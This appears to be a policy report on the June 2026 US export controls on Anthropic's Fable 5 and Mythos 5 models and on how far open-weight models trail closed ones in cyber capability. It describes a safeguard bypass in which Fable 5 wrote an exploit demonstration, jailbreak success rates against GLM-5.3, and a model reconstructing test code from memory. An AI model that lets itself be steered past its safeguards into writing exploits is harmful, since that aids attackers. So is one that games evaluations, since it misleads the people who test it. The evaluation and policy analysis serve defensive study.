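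By Nolan's account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday that his researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. White House officials said they spent hours asking the company to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and that nobody had previously mentioned a national security threat.

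The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to send either model abroad or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic had justified Project Glasswing with much the same case for delay, but the government wanted the time for its own defences.

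According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown was complete because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A developer can estimate users' locations from their internet connections, but a location, email address or payment card does not distinguish an American citizen in Seattle from a colleague on a work visa. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, so Anthropic may know the company but not the person. Anthropic would have had to collect and check passports or residence papers for a service that, by the company's own account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

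On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic now had to confirm only that an organisation was approved, and no longer had to check each user's nationality. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users by name, which it could not do for a product open to anyone.

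The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do this or circumstances changed. Anthropic and the government were still deciding when the company's other Glasswing partners, including those in allied countries, could use Mythos 5 again.

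OpenAI released its next model more cautiously. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks, in an announcement quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not think the process was quite optimal. The government got a staged release without a licence requirement, though its order against Anthropic two weeks earlier probably made the request harder to refuse.

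### The disputed triggers

The only reason Lutnick's letter gave was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. It did not explain how they would do so. Officials and unnamed sources have given journalists more specific reasons, but these are hard to reconcile.

The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* summarises a Washington Post report, which cited two White House officials, that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for approval to use Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. When officials checked the additions, they found a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

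Wired later identified the Korean carrier as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The company denies any such links. It earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, but other companies in its parent group have large Chinese interests. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked, and nobody threatened export controls at that point, so the order wasn't needed to end the company's access. The affair may still explain why officials no longer trusted Anthropic to choose its own users.

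*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. This is the weakest of the explanations for the order, because Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the suspicion in their conversations about the bypass and the controls.

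The bypass is better documented, because both sides agree that officials raised it with Anthropic before the order. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the problem, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

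Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. More than 80 security executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so an American licence requirement could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese military intelligence.

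Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but its list of models is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check. A bigger problem is that the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. Officials may have worried about what a more skilled person could get with the same technique. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the safeguards still does not reach the dangerous abilities. It also trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

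According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not shown that CAISI had a lower opinion of the safeguards before the order.

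### The legal mechanism

The Commerce Department could act within a day because it did not have to write a rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department its powers, and BIS, the bureau behind the 2015 draft on intrusion software, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS puts an item on a public list, and every exporter of that item must follow the same conditions. BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

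Lutnick cited two powers. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The rule on deemed exports extended the order to anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic could apply for individual licences through a BIS website. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it let foreigners use the models without a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026).

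The powers did not fit the order very well. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a few countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners, including civilians from countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the section so broadly.

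Section 4817 also has a procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do. That does not quite answer the members' question, which was about the section 4817 procedure.

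### Whether using a hosted model exports it

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of the model, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

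The government could respond in two ways. The first is to point to distillation. If a customer can use a model's answers to train a copy, giving access may amount to handing over the technology. But the regulations treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also slow and needs an enormous number of questions. The risk is a good reason to watch for customers who are copying a model, but it doesn't make each answer a transfer of the model.

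The other answer, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some outputs are themselves controlled technology. Know-how for developing intrusion software is on the control list, so a detailed explanation of how to build an exploit might need a licence. This seems the stronger theory, but it supports a much narrower order. The need for a licence would depend on the content of each answer, and the existing exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response would cover some answers. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of output. On this theory, blocking all foreign use would make sense only if the safeguards could not block controlled answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

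Kessler defended the order as based on the risks of "the dissemination of the model", a defence that holds only if access counts as dissemination. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The order's withdrawal a week later probably left the court with little to decide.

### ECCN 4E091, the earlier control on weights

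The government once had an export control written for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created it in January 2025 as Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the weights of advanced closed-weight models. The control excluded open-weight models because nobody can contain a file after its developer has published it.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie describes 4E091 as unenforced. In practice, developers do not need a licence under the rule.

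If BIS had enforced 4E091, foreigners could still have used Fable 5, because they never received its weights. The rule would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein warns that a control of this kind could keep researchers away from the models whose safeguards they were supposed to repair. The June order thus went further than the rule the same administration had rejected as too burdensome. It also did not restrict open-weight models, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that week.

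### Comparison with the 2015 proposal

BIS was behind both the June order and the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software, and both covered work that defenders do every day.

| | Draft rule of May 2015 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object controlled | A category of tools and know-how connected with intrusion software | Two named models, including remote use |
| Who needed a licence | Any exporter | Anthropic |
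| Exemptions at the start | Exports to Canada, and exports to or for the US government | None for foreign users |
| Consultation | Two months of public comment | Private calls with the company |
| Took effect | Never | The same day |
| Time to correction | BIS dropped the draft soon after the comments closed, and its replacement took effect in 2022 | 14 days to a partial exemption, 18 to withdrawal |

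The 2026 order seems to have been corrected faster than the 2015 draft, since a company that had lost its product overnight had a strong reason to negotiate and the government could change the order by letter. But the order's wording was first tested by the shutdown itself. The 2015 draft did much less damage before it was corrected, because BIS asked for comments before it took effect, which gave companies such as Symantec time to explain how many licences they would need.

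The long revision of the intrusion-software controls produced public definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response that any company can rely on. The June exemption was a list of approved organisations, and it ended with the order. If Lutnick reimposed the controls, a hospital in Toronto would have no published exemption to rely on.

### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was, which was part of the trouble in June. Soon after the withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (no practical importance) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

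Assessors score a bypass on four things:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the bypass CJS-0. Riegler and colleagues state this condition more exactly, requiring that a public tool produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help.

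Under this rule, Amazon's technique is CJS-0 if older models give the same results, as Anthropic found, because an attacker then gains nothing from tricking Fable 5. The technique would still probably score high on ease and discoverability, since asking a model to read some code and fix it takes no special skill and the method had been in the news by mid-June. The scale applies the idea of uplift to a single prompt, so the same bypass would score lower once public tools could produce the same results, as in the Log4Shell example.

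Independent research supports distinguishing a successful bypass from a harmful one. Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts to get forbidden material from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40% as successes, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable instructions for causing harm. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% and the researcher confirmed 46%. The exact figures are uncertain because only one person read the answers, but other automated graders also found a large gap between the two models.

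Under this scale, Anthropic and the government could still have the argument they had in June. Assessors have to choose which public tools to use for the comparison and how much time and expert help to allow with them. If they judge only the examples that the finder submitted, they may give a zero to a trick that a more skilled user could use to unlock much more. Anthropic also drafted the scale just after a dispute that the scale's first step would have settled in the company's favour. Assessors can raise a rating when the rubric underestimates the danger, but somebody has to decide when it does, and an outside body would be more convincing in that role than the model's developer.

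### What governs releases in December 2026

The main American arrangement is voluntary. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and to choose trusted early users with officials. The order includes classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly gives no authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements.

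The White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in mid-October. Conner could not tell which models the framework covers or whether a developer who follows it may share a model with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

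The framework is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order. Anthropic has separately promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help with the testing, and promptly report serious bypasses.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had binding obligations under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability, as Riegler and colleagues note.

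Congress has not passed a law on releasing frontier models. The bill closest to the June dispute is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed this power, which is one of the better arguments that the bureau did not already have it.

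Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the voluntary review exempts open-weight models from American companies. This exemption is odd, since testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. It will matter little if open-weight models stay far enough behind closed ones.

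## How far open-weight models trail in cyber capability

Premise 3 of the case for restriction is that open-weight models trail restricted ones by long enough for defenders to use the delay. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, nobody knew how long it would be before people could download a similar model. In late August, a little under five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published an open-weight model that came close to matching it. Other measurements of the lag range from about three months to about eight, mostly because testers measured different skills or counted from different dates.

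### Computing a lag

Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the earliest closed-weight model that scored at least as well on the same test and counting the time between the two releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) writes the lag as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed-weight model had reached its score.

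Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On short hacking tasks set by Britain's AISI, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore reflects results from two kinds of test, not a margin of error.

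A lag measures how long ago closed-weight models reached the open-weight model's level, not how far ahead the best one is now. On the general-ability index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model 3.4 months older, but the best closed-weight model when GLM-5.2 came out scored 60.

The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind.

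### AISI's tests of July 2026

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. It rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token.)

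GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, though eight tasks are few for a comparison at expert level. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

AISI's "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can sustain a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack starts after the intruder has got in. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed-weight models even when it was new.

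AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the planning problem but probably not the missing skill.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks easy enough that both models solved them every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run the DeepSeek model more than forty times for the price of one Opus run. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so the real costs may have differed.

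AISI cautioned that matching Opus 4.6 did not mean open-weight models would soon match the models of April 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### ExploitBench and Kimi K3

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found the same lag for GLM-5.2 using different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

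CAISI combines several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for comparing students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Each model's ability estimate therefore accounts for how hard its tasks were, so CAISI can compare models that were not all tested on the same tasks.

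One of the tests is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it does not have to find the flaw. It then tries to write the most powerful exploit it can. The test has 16 levels of achievement, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. CAISI reports the percentage of these achievements a model earns, so a model can score quite well without completing an exploit.

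Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Because K3 produced no complete exploits, its lag on them could not be calculated.

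Kimi K3 came closer on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had done so in three of ten runs in April, and by July the two best closed-weight models succeeded six and seven times. Kimi K3's lag was therefore just over three months if one completed run counts as catching up, and longer if it has to match Mythos Preview's success rate. The network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack shows only that a model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has been given access.

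### GLM-5.3

Less than a month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's own ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double that of GLM-5.2 two months earlier. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company and its partners used the model to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, and rated more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk.

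The table compares the ExploitBench scores. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the average for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
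| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 21.4%, or 24% in the later joint test | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 32.2% | Shen |
| Leading American models (average, July) | Closed | 76.2% | Shen |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in ChinaTechNews |

Z.ai's score may not be strictly comparable with the others, because CAISI runs its own version of the test. But outside testers at Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement. They reported in October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

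Anthropic also tested the model and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could, and that the head start Project Glasswing had given defenders was over. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close, not equal. Anthropic has an interest in portraying a competitor's open-weight model as dangerous. But the finding is also awkward for the company, because in June it had expected many other developers to have comparable models in six to twelve months, and Z.ai had one in less than three.

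GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, drawn from real incidents, in which it had to plan an attack, move between machines and recover from mistakes. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed-weight models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That suggests a lag of about eight months, though Irregular described a general pattern rather than equal scores.

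In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by six to seven months. On its index of cyber ability, which combines many tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Mythos Preview scores 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

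Epoch and AISI counted the lag from different dates, so Epoch's result does not mean that the lag had grown since AISI's study. Epoch counted back from October to March and April, when closed-weight models had reached GLM-5.3's level. AISI counted back from the date GLM-5.2's weights were published. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and counting from then, the same scores put it a little under five months behind Mythos Preview, the first closed-weight model to score above 160.

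### The delayed release

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Anthropic had done something similar on a larger scale with Project Glasswing. Yet Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools.

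Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, as promised, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). By then, Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring do not cover downloaded copies of the model.

The training did not hold up well either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused nothing, so the testers did not need any bypass techniques.

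The delay gave the chosen partners two weeks to look for flaws before everyone else could, but it seems to have achieved little else. Two weeks is enough to find many bugs but seldom enough to get patches onto people's machines, and safeguards that users can bypass or remove do not add time. Still, Z.ai had accepted that a model can be too good at hacking to publish as soon as it is ready, though it drew a much weaker conclusion from this than Anthropic did.

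### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further in October, saying it had made its next model worse at hacking before release. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. By Raschka's calculation, it lagged by 64 days in general ability, one of the shortest lags for any major open-weight model since 2024.

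Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the model's cyber skills by removing hacking data before it released the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a launch announcement to explain how the company had measured the model's ability to write exploits and then reduced it. Outside testers do not seem to have published an estimate of how far the model trails in cyber capability, so it is unclear how well this worked.

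Leaving a skill out of a model's training should work for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because people who download the model can't unlock a skill it never learned. But it may not work indefinitely. Z.ai's results suggest that a strong general model can improve very quickly at writing exploits once its developer gives it the right practice, and anyone with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro could try the same. Most criminals lack the computing power to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but a state could have it.

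The case also shows why a general capability index is a poor guide to how far open-weight models trail in cyber capability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. A developer can deliberately make its model's cyber lag longer than that, as Moonshot says it did, or shorter, as Z.ai tried to do.

### Rival closed-weight models

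Anthropic's closed-weight competitors caught up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models are three points apart on Epoch's cyber index. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

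CAISI's results are more mixed. On a set of hard hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the test's uncertainty. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched Mythos Preview at most tasks within weeks, but not at writing exploits, the ability that was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

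OpenAI also narrowed this gap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by 23 June OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. By October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same on Epoch's cyber index.

So a single company can keep a capability to itself for a few weeks, or perhaps two or three months for the hardest skill. After that, defenders keep their head start only if the company's competitors restrict access too.

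### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models trail by more on long tasks than on short ones, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's study. So an attacker who wants help with a single exploit won't have to wait as long for open-weight models to catch up as one who wants a model to run a whole intrusion unattended.

The results also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that even a short prompt recommended by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Attackers with a particular target have more reason to experiment than testers comparing many models.

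Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens or messages. CAISI, for example, stopped each ExploitBench task after 300 messages. But an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At AISI's prices, $85 buys 100 million tokens from Opus 4.6, about 185 million from GLM-5.2 and about 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra tokens help a model that succeeds occasionally and can try again, but not one that is stuck.

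Scores can also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs to test whether GLM-5.3 would find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. This does not necessarily distort the lag, because the model sometimes reconstructed the code only after finding the flaw, and closed-weight models also reconstruct code from memory. But a good score on well-known code may not carry over to a company's private software, which the model has never seen.

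Most published comparisons also leave out the safeguards that an outsider would meet first. CAISI and AISI, for example, tested the American models with their outer safeguards turned off. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to continue on ten ExploitBench tasks, although it did refuse most openly malicious requests. An opportunist who asks for a working exploit may therefore get more help from an open-weight model several months behind than from the best closed-weight model, so for that person the lag could be zero or even negative.

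### When the clock starts and stops

All these estimates use release dates. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case they had exclusive control of the capability for longer than estimated. That extra time does little for outside defenders, who cannot start work until the developer gives them access. For Project Glasswing, the right starting date is therefore 7 April, when Anthropic announced the project.

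The end date is less clear because somebody has to run the published model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, the precision CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. An Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, has about 141 gigabytes of memory, so three of them would hold the weights, and a single rented server with eight would have plenty of memory left to run the model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least twenty H200s at the same precision. The sceptical guess from April that a model like Mythos would need about a hundred chips was therefore reasonable for a model of that size, but Z.ai came close to the same ability with the much smaller GLM-5.3.

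Attackers don't even need their own chips, because companies sell access to popular open-weight models by the token. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack recent versions of Firefox with about $1,000 worth of computing.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

If open-weight models always trail closed-weight models by six months, the difference in ability depends on how much closed-weight models improve in that time, so the difference grows if progress speeds up.

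On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If closed-weight models gain 100 points a month, a six-month lag equals 600 points, which multiplies the odds by about 32. On a task that the open-weight model solves 10% of the time, the best closed-weight model would then succeed about 78% of the time. If progress doubles to 200 points a month, the same lag equals 1,200 points and multiplies the odds by 1,000, so the closed-weight model would succeed about 99% of the time. Both monthly rates are invented for illustration.

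When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it was only four months behind the frontier by AISI's and CAISI's measurements. But Mythos Preview had made a jump in April, and GLM-5.2 trailed it by 36 percentage points on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 in July, yet it trailed the average of the leading American models by 44 points because they had improved even more. GLM-5.3 then reduced the gap with that July average to about 22 points, if Z.ai's score is comparable.

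Whether the lag or the gap matters more depends on the target. A hospital with old, unpatched equipment is in danger once attackers can download a model good enough to break into it, however much better closed-weight models are. A browser maker that keeps testing its code with the best available model benefits from a larger gap, because it can find flaws that the attackers' model would miss. In October the gap on Epoch's cyber index was 11 points, with the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 160 and the best closed-weight models at 171. Mythos Preview scored 165, closer to GLM-5.3 than to the new leaders.

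## Whether small models with good tooling can replace the restricted one

An attacker who cannot get the restricted model may not have to wait for an open-weight model to match it, because a weaker model in a good harness might already do the same work. If so, the restriction denies attackers very little, and premise 1 of the case for it fails however long open-weight models take to catch up. The security start-up AISLE argued something close to this within days of the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and others have since criticised, repeated and extended its tests.

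### What Mythos Preview added

Epoch AI's June 2026 review combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

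Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models. Epoch points out that some early comparisons used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests were too easy to separate the two. Harder tests appeared that spring, including *ExploitGym* (2026). *ExploitGym* contains 898 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The model gets a description of a flaw and must exploit the flaw to run code of its choice. Anthropic, which worked with the test's designers, reports that Mythos Preview beat every other model evaluated.

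The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding them had probably risen too, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the larger budget.

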